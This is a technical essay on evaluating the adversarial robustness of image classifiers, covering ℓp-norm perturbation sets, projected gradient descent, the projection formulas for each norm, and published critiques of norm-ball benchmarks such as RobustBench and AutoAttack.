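# Adversarial robustness evaluation beyond ℓp norms, and the limits of projected gradient descent

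## What a robustness score measures

An image classifier is a program, almost always a neural network, that takes an image and returns a label such as "cat" or "truck". The usual measure of its performance is clean accuracy, the share of test images that it labels correctly. Adversarial robustness is how well the labels hold up when an opponent deliberately alters the images. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as an input designed to force a machine learning system into an erroneous output. The best-known examples are photographs that a network mislabels after changes too faint for a person to notice. Researchers have known about these for more than a decade, but networks are still far less robust than human vision, as Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli observe in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential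 misalignment* (2026).

Random testing is poor at finding rare failures. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. An attacker needs only one failure and can search for it deliberately, so robustness evaluation also searches for failures instead of sampling inputs at random.

The search must be limited, because an opponent with no restrictions could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a truck, and a classifier would then be right to output "truck". For each original input x, the evaluator therefore fixes a perturbation set S(x), which contains the changed inputs that an attack may use in place of x. Many papers call this the threat model, though a threat model also covers what the opponent wants and knows. Evaluators usually assume that the opponent knows everything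 about the network. A single number, the budget ε, typically sets the size of S(x). On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, the most common choice lets each colour value change by at most 8/255, or eight steps on the usual 0-to-255 scale.

That set is an ℓ∞ ball. The ℓ∞ norm of a change is the largest absolute value among its entries, the ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. An ℓp ball contains every input whose difference from x has ℓp norm at most ε. The set need not be a ball, or even small. For a malware detector, it could contain every altered version of a program that still does its harmful work.

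Robust accuracy is the fraction of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly at every point of S(x). *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses this definition for a public leaderboard of defended models. An image that the classifier mislabels without an attack also counts as a failure, so robust accuracy combines ordinary mistakes with adversarial ones. An attack's success rate therefore equals one minus robust accuracy only for a model with perfect clean accuracy, as *RobustBlack* (2024) notes. If a model labels 90 of 100 images correctly and an attack changes 25 of those 90 to wrong labels, robust accuracy is 65%, but the attack's success rate is about 28%.

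Unlike robust accuracy, which describes a model's performance on a whole test set, the robustness radius is defined for a single input, as the smallest distance from that input at which the model's answer changes. For a linear classifier, which returns the sign of w·x + b, *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) derives an exact formula. The radius in ℓp distance is |w·x + b| divided by the ℓq norm of w, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. For example, if w = (3, 4) and w·x + b = 1, the radius is 1/4 in ℓ1 distance, 1/5 in ℓ2 distance and 1/7 in ℓ∞ distance. The input and the decision boundary are the same in all three cases, so a radius means little unless the reader knows which distance was used.

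### The two optimisation problems

Both quantities come from constrained optimisation problems, which Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, call the max-loss form and the min-radius form. Write f(x′) for the network's scores on a changed input x′, with one score fᵢ for each class i, and y for the correct class. The max-loss form is

maximise loss(f(x′), y) over all x′ in S(x),

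where the loss is a number that grows as the scores get worse. The min-radius form is

minimise d(x, x′) over all x′ for which some wrong class scores at least as high as y,

where d is the chosen distance. In both, x′ must also be a valid image, with every pixel value between 0 and 1.

When S(x) is the ball of radius ε under d, the two forms give the same information about a given budget, because the ball contains an adversarial example exactly when the smallest distance is no more than ε. An attack that minimises distance also gives robust accuracy at every budget from a single run, since one can count how many distances exceed each ε. An attack that maximises loss has to run again for each budget, or do a binary search on each image. Liang and colleagues argue on these grounds that accuracy at one preset ε is often a bad measure, and that the individual radii are more informative. But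 the min-radius form needs a distance, so only the max-loss form is available when rules define S(x) and no single number orders its members.

The loss in the max-loss form is a proxy for misclassification. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Suppose the network gives the correct class 0.40 and two rivals 0.30 each on one candidate input, and gives the correct class 0.45 and a single rival 0.55 on another. Cross-entropy is higher for the first candidate (0.92 against 0.80), but only the second is misclassified. A search that maximised cross-entropy perfectly could therefore miss an input that fools the classifier. The margin loss, which is the highest score for a wrong class minus the score for the correct class, avoids this problem because it is positive exactly when the label is wrong.

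Computing exact robust accuracy on ℓp balls is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, as Croce and colleagues note, so evaluators approximate it. An attack that finds a misclassified point inside S(x) proves that the model is not robust on that image, but a failed attack is inconclusive because the search may have missed such a point. Attacks therefore give an upper bound on robust accuracy. Certificates, which are proofs that no point of S(x) changes the label, give a lower bound, often a loose one.

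### Searching inside the set

The standard search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It repeats one update:

x ← P_S(x + t∇loss(x)).

Here x is the current candidate, which starts at the original input or at a random point near it. Each iteration moves x along the gradient ∇loss, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, with step size t. If the step leaves the perturbation set S, the projection P_S moves x back to the nearest point in the set. The method is called "descent" because increasing the loss decreases its negative. For ℓ∞ balls, the usual version keeps only the sign of each entry of the gradient, so that every pixel value moves by the same amount. With a step of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255, a pixel value that starts at the original and moves the same way each time reaches the edge of the ball after four steps, and the projection cancels the fifth.

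PGD stops at a stationary point, where a step followed by projection leads back to the same place, but this need not be the worst point in the set. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested how much this matters by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points in the ℓ∞ ball around each of several images. The runs ended in many different places, but with very similar losses. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do significantly better than PGD, though they granted that isolated, much worse points might exist. The conjecture concerns PGD run until its loss plateaus, and according to *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025), strong PGD attacks may need thousands of iterations to estimate robustness accurately.

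Penalty methods and reparametrisation are alternatives to projection for handling a constraint. A penalty method replaces the hard limit with a penalty that grows as x′ moves further outside the ball, so the search maximises loss(x′) − λ·max(0, d(x, x′) − ε). The search ends outside the set if the weight λ is too small, and does little except stay inside if λ is too large. The method doesn't guarantee that its answer is feasible, meaning inside S(x). Reparametrisation writes the changed input as x′ = T(x, θ), for instance "x rotated by the angle θ", and searches for the worst θ instead of the worst pixels. Every allowed θ yields a feasible image by construction, but the search can reach only images that T can produce.

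Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, compared several ways of enforcing the simple constraint that pixel values stay between 0 and 1. Projection clips each value to that range. Their reparametrisation sets each value to ½(tanh w + 1), which is in the range for any w. In 1,000 attacks on a classifier of handwritten digits, using the best of seven objectives and randomly chosen target labels, the average ℓ2 distance to an adversarial example was 3.41 with projection and 3.47 with reparametrisation. The choice of objective mattered far more, changing results by up to a factor of three. They handled the other constraint, that the label be wrong, with a penalty of weight c. When c was below 0.1, the attack rarely succeeded, and when c was above 1, it always succeeded but made larger changes than necessary.

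### Three errors and their directions

Suppose a classifier labels 100 test images correctly. For 40 of them, S(x) contains at least one image that fools the classifier. An attack returns a fooling image for 25 of the 100, but 5 of the returned images lie outside S(x).

| What counts as a broken image | Number | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Any image with a fooling point inside S(x) | 40 | 60% |
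| Only the attack's feasible successes | 20 | 80% |
| Everything the attack returns | 25 | 75% |

The true robust accuracy is 60%, and the attack has established only an upper bound of 80%. The 20-point gap is the error from using a weak attack, which always overstates robustness. In practice this error can be large. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) re-tested published defences with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported in all but one case, and the drop exceeded 10 percentage points in 13 of 49 cases and 30 points in 8. The result is a reason to check for a weak attack before trusting a published score. It is not by itself evidence against gradient search, because two of the four attacks are versions of PGD with automatic step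 sizes.

Counting infeasible outputs pushes the score the other way. In the example, it lowers the score from 80% to 75%. This is closer to the true value, but only by luck, because the five infeasible outputs do not show whether the original images can be broken inside S(x). If the attack had returned 25 infeasible images along with the same 20 feasible ones, the score would have been 55%, which is below the true value even though the attack missed half of the breakable images. An attack guarantees only that the reported score is not too low, and counting infeasible outputs removes that guarantee.

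An adversarial example can be infeasible because the attack used the wrong constraint set. If a defence claims robustness to ℓ2 changes of norm at most 1.5, Carlini and colleagues consider an adversarial example with ℓ∞ norm below 0.1 useful research, but not a break of the defence. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.1 makes an ℓ2 change of about 5.5, well above the claimed limit. An example can also be infeasible because its pixel values have not been rounded. Optimisers work with continuous values, while image files store whole numbers from 0 to 255, and rounding may undo a very small change. Carlini and Wagner rounded before counting successes. When rounding made an attack fail, they repaired it in every case by adjusting one pixel at a time.

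The remaining error comes from S(x). The definition of robust accuracy assumes that the original label is still correct for every member of this set. If it is wrong for some members, the score can be too high or too low even when the search is perfect.

A robustness score can make a model look too weak. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a CIFAR-10 model that reached 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, and examined the 2,629 altered images that fooled it. They judged 727 of them invalid because the image no longer clearly showed an object of its labelled class. Without those images, the score rises to 79.49%. The raters were three members of the research team plus the language model GPT-4, so the exact count deserves some caution. The correction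 is also one-sided, because nobody inspected the 7,371 altered images that the model labelled "correctly", some of which might also have changed class.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for changes that alter what an image shows but not the model's prediction. They took a handwritten-digit classifier certified to have at least 87% robust accuracy for ℓ∞ changes up to 0.4. One of them edited 50 digits by hand, within that limit, so that each looked like a different digit. For 88% of the edited images, at least 70% of the human raters agreed on a new label. The model's prediction matched the humans' label on 12% of the 50. The certificate was mathematically sound, and the model did keep its original predictions within the limit, but those predictions were wrong for these edited images.

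Shrinking the budget removes such cases but also excludes larger changes that people would ignore, such as a small shift of the whole picture. A better distance might avoid this dilemma. If inputs with the same true label were always closer together than inputs with different labels, one could classify any new input correctly by copying the label of its nearest labelled example. Constructing such a distance is therefore as hard as solving the classification task perfectly, as Tramèr and colleagues prove.

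## Why norm balls became the standard

The earliest work on adversarial examples in neural networks did not restrict perturbations to a fixed set. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues took photographs that a network classified correctly and looked for the smallest change, measured by ℓ2 distance, that would alter the label (*Adversarial Examples*, 2018). Liang and colleagues trace the min-radius form, which minimizes the size of the change instead of setting a limit in advance, back to this work. According to *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018), the result was a puzzle about how networks see and had no security motivation.

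The fixed ball came with Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy in 2014. They proposed reporting a classifier's error rate over all changes up to a preset norm, and they preferred ℓ∞. Their reason, as *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) summarises it, was that digital sensors round brightness to whole steps and so cannot register a change that stays small enough at every pixel. Gilmer and colleagues describe the ball as a way to propagate labels. Someone labels one photograph, every image within distance ε inherits that label, and the evaluator can then score a model on inputs that nobody has ever looked at. Goodfellow and his co-authors meant this as a toy problem with an easy evaluation, and hoped that its solution would carry over to harder problems. (Goodfellow signed both papers, so this is partly his own account of what he intended.)

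Mądry and colleagues then used PGD to search the ball and trained networks on the images it found, a method known as adversarial training. By mid-2018, Gilmer and colleagues had identified well over fifty papers that drew an image at random from the data and searched an ℓp ball around it. Three papers on attacks had together shown that 18 proposed defences were weaker than reported. AutoAttack standardised the search in 2020, and RobustBench built its leaderboard on AutoAttack. RobustBench started with ℓ∞ and ℓ2 because, according to its site, they are "the most studied settings in the literature", and by then researchers studied these two balls largely because earlier researchers had.

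The leaderboards now hold more than 120 models. The adversarial leaderboards cover only ℓ∞ and ℓ2 changes. Others cover common corruptions, such as blur and fog, which no attacker chooses. In 2022, Croce and colleagues added a more realistic set of corruptions for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the reference budgets for CIFAR-10 are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2, and those for ImageNet are 4/255 and 3.0. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) lists these values and points out that no available benchmark covers sparse changes, which alter a few pixels by a lot.

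### The argument for the ball

The case for ℓp balls has four premises:

1. A change with a small norm leaves the true label as it was.
2. The ball is a useful part of the set of changes that people would not notice, even if it is far from all of it.
3. The best step inside the ball and the projection back onto it are cheap to compute.
4. A fixed set lets researchers compare defences and prove things about them.

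Only the claims about labels and visibility affect what a score means. People like the norm ball because it takes little compute, makes results comparable and allows proofs, but all of this would be true even if the ball measured nothing of interest.

### Whether the label survives

How reliably a small perturbation preserves an image's true label depends on the norm used to measure it. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, argued for ℓ∞ with examples from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. One 7 and one 9 in MNIST are only 3.21 apart in ℓ2 distance. Adding or subtracting 0.3 at each of the 784 pixels leaves a digit readable, but that change has an ℓ2 size of 8.4. An ℓ2 ball around the 7 that is big enough to contain such noise therefore also contains the 9. The same two digits are 0.996 apart in ℓ∞ distance, almost the maximum, so an ℓ∞ ball of radius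 0.3 around the 7 contains the noise but not the 9.

This comparison uses only the digits in the collection, so a ball that excludes every 9 among them can still contain a perfectly good 9 that isn't. Tramèr and colleagues searched for such images both by hand and automatically. Their program took a test digit and found the closest image of a different digit, trying small rotations and shifts of each candidate. In the version that limits the number of changed pixels, it then grouped the differing pixels into clusters and copied over only some of the clusters. Forty people labelled the results.

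| Change to the digit | Images that people gave a new label |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| About 25 pixels, automatic | 55% |
| ℓ∞ up to 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| ℓ∞ up to 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞ up to 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| ℓ∞ up to 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The 0.3 row matters most because Mądry and colleagues trained their well-known digit classifier for that budget. About a quarter of the edited digits changed class at 0.3. This is a lower bound, because the ball may contain a 5 even if an editor fails to turn a 3 into one. Adversarial training made the models worse on images whose class had changed. When automatic changes at 0.3 altered the human label, an undefended network agreed with the new label 33% of the time, while a network trained with PGD at 0.3 never did, because it had learned to give the same answer throughout the ball.

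MNIST is admittedly an unusual case, because its images are almost pure black and white and a budget of 0.3 is nearly ten times the usual one for colour photographs. The examples on photographs that Tramèr and colleagues collect from other work also use large budgets. A change of 16/255 can make an ImageNet cat look like a print on a shower curtain, which is another ImageNet class, and changes of 32/255 can turn an image of one CIFAR-10 class into another. Random noise of the same size as the shower-curtain change doesn't alter what a viewer sees in the image. A typical perturbation in such a ball is therefore harmless, but that is little reassurance when an evaluation searches for the worst one.

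At 8/255, the best evidence is the human check by Bartoldson and colleagues, which found 727 invalid images, about 7% of the CIFAR-10 test set. For the images that fooled the model, the three human raters' accuracy was on average 25% lower on the attacked versions than on the unaltered ones, so blurry originals do not explain the result. In 39% of the invalid images, the model and most of the raters gave the same wrong answer. If people could correctly label every attacked image that the model got right, their accuracy on the whole benchmark would be about 90%, so a model scoring 100% would have to keep the original labels on images that people would label differently.

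These images came from attacks on a very robust network, which probably matters because Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which images made against robust networks fooled people more easily than images made against ordinary ones. If that holds generally, the label premise was safer for the fragile networks of 2014 and weakens as defences improve. Their short-term remedy is to have people find the invalid images and remove them from the benchmark. This is workable for one model, but an attack generates new images for every model, so people would have to repeat the check each time.

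### Whether people would notice

In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (2018), Sharif, Bauer and Reiter tested whether two images at the same distance from an original look equally like it. They recruited 399 people online and showed each person unaltered images, altered images meant to still look like the original, or altered images meant not to. For the photographs, they ran gradient attacks at a fixed distance and used SSIM, a measure of structural similarity, to steer one version towards the original's appearance and the other away from it. For the digits, a team member made the misleading versions by hand. The table gives the average share of correct labels.

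| Images and distance | Unaltered | Altered, similar | Altered, dissimilar |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4–5% of pixels changed | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 distance 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ distance 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

So when two images are changed by the same distance in the norm, people may recognise one easily while most of them mislabel the other. Mislabelling is also a lenient test of visibility, because people may notice a change and still name the object correctly. The study's weak point is its large budgets. An ℓ2 distance of 6 is twelve times today's reference value for CIFAR-10, and an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1 is about three times 8/255. Sharif and colleagues concede that with lower limits it may be impossible to fool people at all. Their results refute the idea that a norm measures visual similarity, but leave open whether nearly everything inside a ball of radius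 8/255 looks the same to a viewer.

The claim that a norm ball excludes most of the changes people overlook is much harder to dispute. Sharif and colleagues measured two CIFAR-10 images that had been slightly rotated and shifted. At least 3,010 of the 3,072 values differed from the original, the ℓ2 distance was at least 15.83, and the ℓ∞ distance was at least 0.87. To include these images, a ball in either norm would need roughly thirty times its usual radius, and a ball that large would also include pictures of other things. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) notes that networks hardened against ℓ∞ changes remain vulnerable to small rotations and shifts.

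Defenders of the norm ball never needed it to contain every unnoticeable change. If every image in the ball looks like the original, the ball is a subset of the unnoticeable changes, so a model's true robust accuracy on the ball is an upper bound on its robust accuracy over the full set. A low score on the ball therefore implies low robustness on the full set, but a high score shows robustness only inside the ball. Goodfellow had originally hoped for more than this, that methods which solved the ball would solve other sets too. By 2018 Gilmer and colleagues, including Goodfellow, judged that this had not worked out, since the best defences optimised the ball metric directly and the gains seemed not to generalise.

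### Whether attackers care

A perturbation set could match human vision and still be irrelevant to security if real attackers have no reason to stay inside it. Gilmer and colleagues reviewed the attack scenarios that defence papers used as motivation. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or put a bag on it. Malware authors can rewrite their code in any way that keeps it working. A pirate streaming a boxing match can crop or re-film the picture, and viewers will tolerate the result. Spammers who hide text in images draw the whole image from scratch, so there is no original to measure a distance from. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker's altered input would have to be indistinguishable from a given original, and found no compelling case.

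They also showed that a norm-ball defence may offer little protection against an attacker who isn't confined to the ball. In their simplest example, the "test set attack", the attacker submits ordinary images until the model gets one wrong. Many defences make this attack easier because they lower accuracy on clean images. Against the digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues, they altered only background pixels more than two steps from a bright stroke. Every digit stayed legible, but robust accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also caused errors, with a median of six tries per error, and required no knowledge of the network.

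The same paper contains some of the reply, because Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors on two points. Gilmer and the others suggested that a model which errs on a larger volume of inputs should be easier to attack. Goodfellow answered that volume is mostly irrelevant, and that security depends on whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. A single gradient step finds an error in most undefended networks with very high probability, even though the points it reaches have zero volume. He also defended work on small norms as basic research that may later have implications for security. On the loss of clean accuracy, the paper reproduces a calculation from his earlier work, in which one defended model was preferable to an undefended one only if attackers using the specified method were present at least 7.1% of the time.

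This argument justifies studying norm balls, but it does little to justify reading a leaderboard score as a security rating. In 2025 the RobustBench site gave a similar explanation of why ℓp robustness is still interesting. It listed security and robustness to unseen changes, but also transfer learning, interpretability, generalisation and the stable training of image generators. The last four are benefits of robust networks whether or not anyone attacks them. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, doubts even the research value of norm balls. He argues that the bound on the perturbation is contrived and has kept researchers attached to types of network for which the problem may have no solution. His article is an opinion piece without new experiments, so it mainly shows that the objection persisted.

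### Cheap steps and a common yardstick

The usual norm balls take little computation to search. Liang and colleagues note that the projection is simple for ℓ∞ and ℓ1, and that an easy two-stage procedure for ℓ2 at least lands inside the set, whereas most other distances have no projection formula. The saving is large because adversarial training runs an attack on every training image. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best model on 500 million samples with ten PGD steps each, which makes five billion projections. They estimate that the ten-step attack already makes a training iteration take nine times as much computation as a regular one. A projection that took as much computation as running the network would have increased the total considerably.

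One worry is that researchers chose norm balls for convenience. Projecting onto them takes little computation because of their geometry, which has nothing to do with what attackers do or what people see. Their defenders answer that researchers could train and test robust networks on norm balls years before workable methods existed for most other sets.

Norm balls also make defences easier to compare. Gilmer and colleagues criticise the standard but grant that its quantifiable rules made follow-up research easier, as the number of papers shows. If two defences were tested against different sets of changes, their scores would not be comparable. Robustness certificates also need a precisely defined set, and a simple one makes the proof easier. But if the set is flawed, the guarantee is flawed too. When Tramèr and colleagues automatically altered 100 digit images within a bound of 0.4, the certified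 classifier agreed with human raters on only 63 of them.

### The choice of ε

Comparing results also requires a common ε, and the choice of ε is the least justified part of the convention. The rounding argument from 2014 does not support 8/255, because rounding erases only changes smaller than half a brightness step, and 8/255 is sixteen times that. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* calls even the use of rounding to pick the norm "reasonable but arbitrary". Sharif and colleagues searched the literature for the largest ℓ2 change that people cannot see, found no evidence for any figure, and settled on 6 by trial. The usual ℓ∞ budget for ImageNet is half that for CIFAR-10, and human eyesight does not obviously explain the difference.

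The arbitrary choice of ε matters because it can change how defences rank. In 2026, Scionis and colleagues used AutoAttack to re-rank 20 CIFAR-10 defences and 10 ImageNet defences at a range of ε values. Under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 moved by at least five places somewhere in the range. Under ℓ∞ on ImageNet, all ten moved by at least two. The CIFAR-10 figure probably overstates the problem for a real leaderboard, because the pool mixes networks trained for different norms. Under ℓ∞, they found only one pair of defences that swapped places above the reference ε, so most of the changes in rank must occur at smaller values, where scores are closer to clean accuracy. Still, a lead of one or two places at ε = 8/255 is weak evidence that one defence is better than another.

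Their alternative is to keep the ball but vary its radius. They plot each model's robust accuracy against ε and compare the area under that curve with the area for an imaginary best model, which withstands on each image the largest change that any model in the pool withstands. This avoids having to pick an ε, but the area covers every ε up to the value at which even the imaginary model gets every image wrong. The strongest CIFAR-10 models in their pool still label about two thirds of the images correctly at 8/255, so the comparison includes values well above that, where the original label is less likely to still fit the altered image.

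## How projection works on norm balls

On the usual norm balls, the uphill step and the projection that make up a PGD iteration both have short formulas. Let δ = x′ − x be the change made so far, g the gradient of the loss and t the step size. The ball is centred on x, so one can project δ and then add x back.

### Steps and projections for the three usual norms

Over a short distance the loss is roughly linear, so a step s raises it by about g·s, where g is the gradient. The steepest step has the largest g·s among steps of norm at most t. In ℓ∞, each entry can move by t independently, so each moves the full distance in the direction of its gradient's sign. In ℓ2, the best step points along the gradient. In ℓ1, the entries share a total movement of t, and the entry whose gradient is largest in absolute value gets all of it because moving that entry raises the loss fastest. For g = (3, −1,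 2) and t = 0.1, the steps are (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) in ℓ∞, (0.080, −0.027, 0.053) in ℓ2 and (0.1, 0, 0) in ℓ1.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an ℓ1 attack that changed one at a time would be very slow. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) explains that attacks therefore change several values at once. SLIDE, an earlier attack, changes the 1% of values with the largest gradients.

Projection maps δ to the point of the ball nearest to it in Euclidean distance. If δ is already inside the ball, projection leaves it unchanged. If δ is outside an ℓ∞ ball, projection clips each entry to [−ε, ε], because the entries don't affect one another. If δ is outside an ℓ2 ball, the nearest point lies on the line from δ to the centre, so projection multiplies δ by ε/‖δ‖₂.

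Projection onto the ℓ1 ball is more complicated. It never changes the sign of an entry, so only the magnitudes matter, and they must add up to at most ε. A Lagrange multiplier λ replaces this shared limit with a penalty of λ per unit of magnitude. Each magnitude v then becomes the z ≥ 0 that minimises ½(z − v)² + λz, which is z = max(v − λ, 0). Entries with magnitude greater than λ move towards zero by λ, and the rest become exactly zero. This operation is called soft-thresholding.

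We still have to find the λ that makes the new magnitudes add up to ε. Non-negative numbers with a fixed sum form a simplex, and Duchi and colleagues showed in 2008 how to project onto one by sorting. Suppose δ = (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) and ε = 0.4. If only the largest entry stayed nonzero, λ would be 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, but the second-largest magnitude, 0.2, is above that, so that entry would stay nonzero too. If the two largest stayed nonzero, λ would be (0.7 − 0.4)/2 = 0.15, and both magnitudes are larger than 0.15. If all three stayed nonzero, λ would be (0.8 − 0.4)/3 ≈ 0.133, but the smallest magnitude is only 0.1. So λ = 0.15. Sorting dominates the running time, which grows as d log d for d pixel values.

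| Norm | Steepest step | Projection | Result for δ = (0.5, −0.2, 0.1), ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | t·sign(g) | Clip each entry to [−ε, ε] | (0.4, −0.2, 0.1) |
| ℓ2 | t·g/‖g‖₂ | Multiply by ε/‖δ‖₂ | (0.365, −0.146, 0.073) |
| ℓ1 | ±t at the entry with the largest gradient | Subtract λ from each magnitude, stopping at 0 | (0.35, −0.05, 0) |

Rescaling can bring a point inside any norm ball, but it is guaranteed to give the nearest point only for ℓ2. For example, halving δ gives (0.25, −0.1, 0.05), which satisfies the ℓ1 budget but is 0.274 from δ. The soft-thresholded point is 0.235 away.

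### Keeping pixel values between 0 and 1

Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1, so the true perturbation set is the part of the ball inside this box. An ℓ∞ ball is also a box, so clipping each pixel to whichever limit is tighter gives the exact projection. If a pixel starts at 0.98 and ε is 0.03, its value can range from 0.95 to 1.

In the other norms the pixels share a budget, and an attack can waste some of it on a pixel that has no room to move. Take x = (1, 0.5) with an ℓ2 budget of 0.4, and a step that leads to (1.4, 0.9). Projecting onto the ball gives (1.283, 0.783), and clipping to the box then gives (1, 0.783). The final change has length 0.283 instead of 0.4 because part of the budget went to the first pixel, which was already at full brightness. The exact projection onto the intersection of the ball and the box is (1, 0.9). Later steps recover most of the shortfall. For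 example, if each one adds 0.1 to both pixels, the ball-then-box attack settles at (1, 0.892).

Clipping to the box first would have given (1, 0.9) in this example. That order also always produces a feasible image, but not always the nearest one. With x = (0.8, 0.5), a budget of 0.25 and a step to (1.2, 0.9), clipping to the box and then projecting onto the ball gives (0.912, 0.724), but the nearest feasible point is (0.977, 0.677). The exact method scales the change by a factor between 0 and 1 and clips the result to the box, using the largest factor that keeps the clipped change within the budget. It searches for only one number, however many pixels the image has.

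Croce and Hein studied this problem for ℓ1, where it is most severe because the budgets are large. The usual ℓ1 budget on CIFAR-10 is 12, enough to change twelve colour values from 0 to 1. If x = (1, 0.5), the step goes to (1.4, 0.9) and the ℓ1 budget is 0.4, ball-then-box returns (1, 0.7) and leaves half the budget unused. The exact projection is again (1, 0.9). To compute it in general, Croce and Hein subtract λ from each magnitude as before, but also limit each magnitude to how far its pixel can move before leaving the box. They find the right λ by sorting the values of λ at which an entry reaches zero or its limit, which still takes time proportional to d log d.

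The box also changes the steepest ℓ1 step. Since no single entry can change by the whole budget, the best step moves the entry with the largest gradient as far as the box allows, then the next largest, until the budget runs out. An entry with a random value can change by 0.5 on average, so a budget of 12 should reach about 24 entries. Croce and Hein calculate an average of 24.7, which partly justifies the earlier practice of moving several entries at once.

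Croce and Hein (2021) prove that projecting onto the ℓ1 ball and then clipping to the box never ends further from the original image x, in ℓ1 distance, than projecting exactly onto the intersection of the two. It usually ends closer when the ball projection falls outside the box. An attack that clips this way therefore has difficulty reaching some parts of the perturbation set. In their tests on two CIFAR-10 models, exact projection strengthened almost every attack, though it helped the older ones only slightly. Their complete set of ℓ1 attacks lowered the robust accuracy of two published models from 54.0% to 46.8% and from 53.0% to 46.5%. The new attacks also use different rules for choosing the step size and the number of entries to change, so these drops are not due to the projection alone.

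Projection onto some intersections has no direct formula, even though each of the sets is easy to project onto. Projecting onto the sets in turn until the point lies in all of them gives a feasible point, but as the (1, 0.783) example shows, it may not be the nearest one. Dykstra's algorithm, which the statistician Richard Dykstra introduced in 1983, corrects this by adding back what the previous projection onto a set removed before projecting onto that set again. In the ℓ2 example, the first round gives (1, 0.783), as before. The ball projection removed 0.117 from each pixel, so the second round starts from (1.117, 0.9) and ends at (1, 0.884). The third gives (1, 0.900) to three decimals. For convex sets that have a point in common, the rounds converge to the exact projection. Each PGD step may need many rounds, however, so a direct formula is preferable where one exists.

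### What convexity guarantees

A set is convex if it contains the segment between any two of its points. All ℓp balls with p ≥ 1 are convex, and so are the box and any intersection of convex sets. A point δ always has exactly one projection onto a closed convex set. If two points of the set were equally near to δ, their midpoint would also be in the set, and it would be nearer.

Projection onto a convex set also never increases the distance between two points, so a small numerical error in δ cannot grow when the attack projects. And it cannot turn a step along the gradient into a step downhill. Let x⁺ be the projection of x + t·g. Because the set is convex, the line from x⁺ back to x + t·g makes an angle of at least 90° with the line from x⁺ to any other point of the set, including x. Writing this out as an inequality gives

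g·(x⁺ − x) ≥ ‖x⁺ − x‖²/t.

The right-hand side is positive whenever x⁺ differs from x, so with a small enough step, the loss rises until PGD reaches a stationary point. A projection that is easy to compute doesn't by itself provide these guarantees. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2019) gives simple projections for ℓ0 balls, which limit the number of changed pixels, but these balls are not convex.

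A convex constraint set does not make the loss concave. If the loss were concave, it would have no separate peaks and every stationary point would be a worst case, but the loss of a neural network is not concave. Suppose δ is a single number from −1 to 1 and the loss is δ² + 0.5δ. A run that starts above −0.25 climbs to δ = 1, where the loss is 1.5. A run that starts below −0.25 climbs to δ = −1, where the loss is only 0.5. Even though the projection is exact, a uniformly random start misses the worst case 37.5% of the time. Three independent starts all miss it only about 5% of the time, which is why evaluators restart PGD.

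### Whether the stationary points are good enough

Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times per image and found similar final losses, which is the best evidence that its stationary points are usually good enough. The end points were about as far apart as random points in the ℓ∞ ball, and their directions from the original image were nearly at right angles to each other. The loss dipped midway along the segment between two end points, so they were separate peaks, but it stayed well above the loss at a random point. This held for both normally and adversarially trained networks.

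These results cover a few images from two datasets and concern cross-entropy in ℓ∞ balls, so they provide little evidence about other norms. Similar losses also do not guarantee similar labels. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded 20-step PGD runs against small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of greyscale clothing images. The loss levelled off before the last step, but the average loss curves looked much alike for adversarially trained networks with substantially different robust accuracies. The study is small and uses one network design, but it gives a reason not to treat a flat loss curve as proof that an evaluation is sound.

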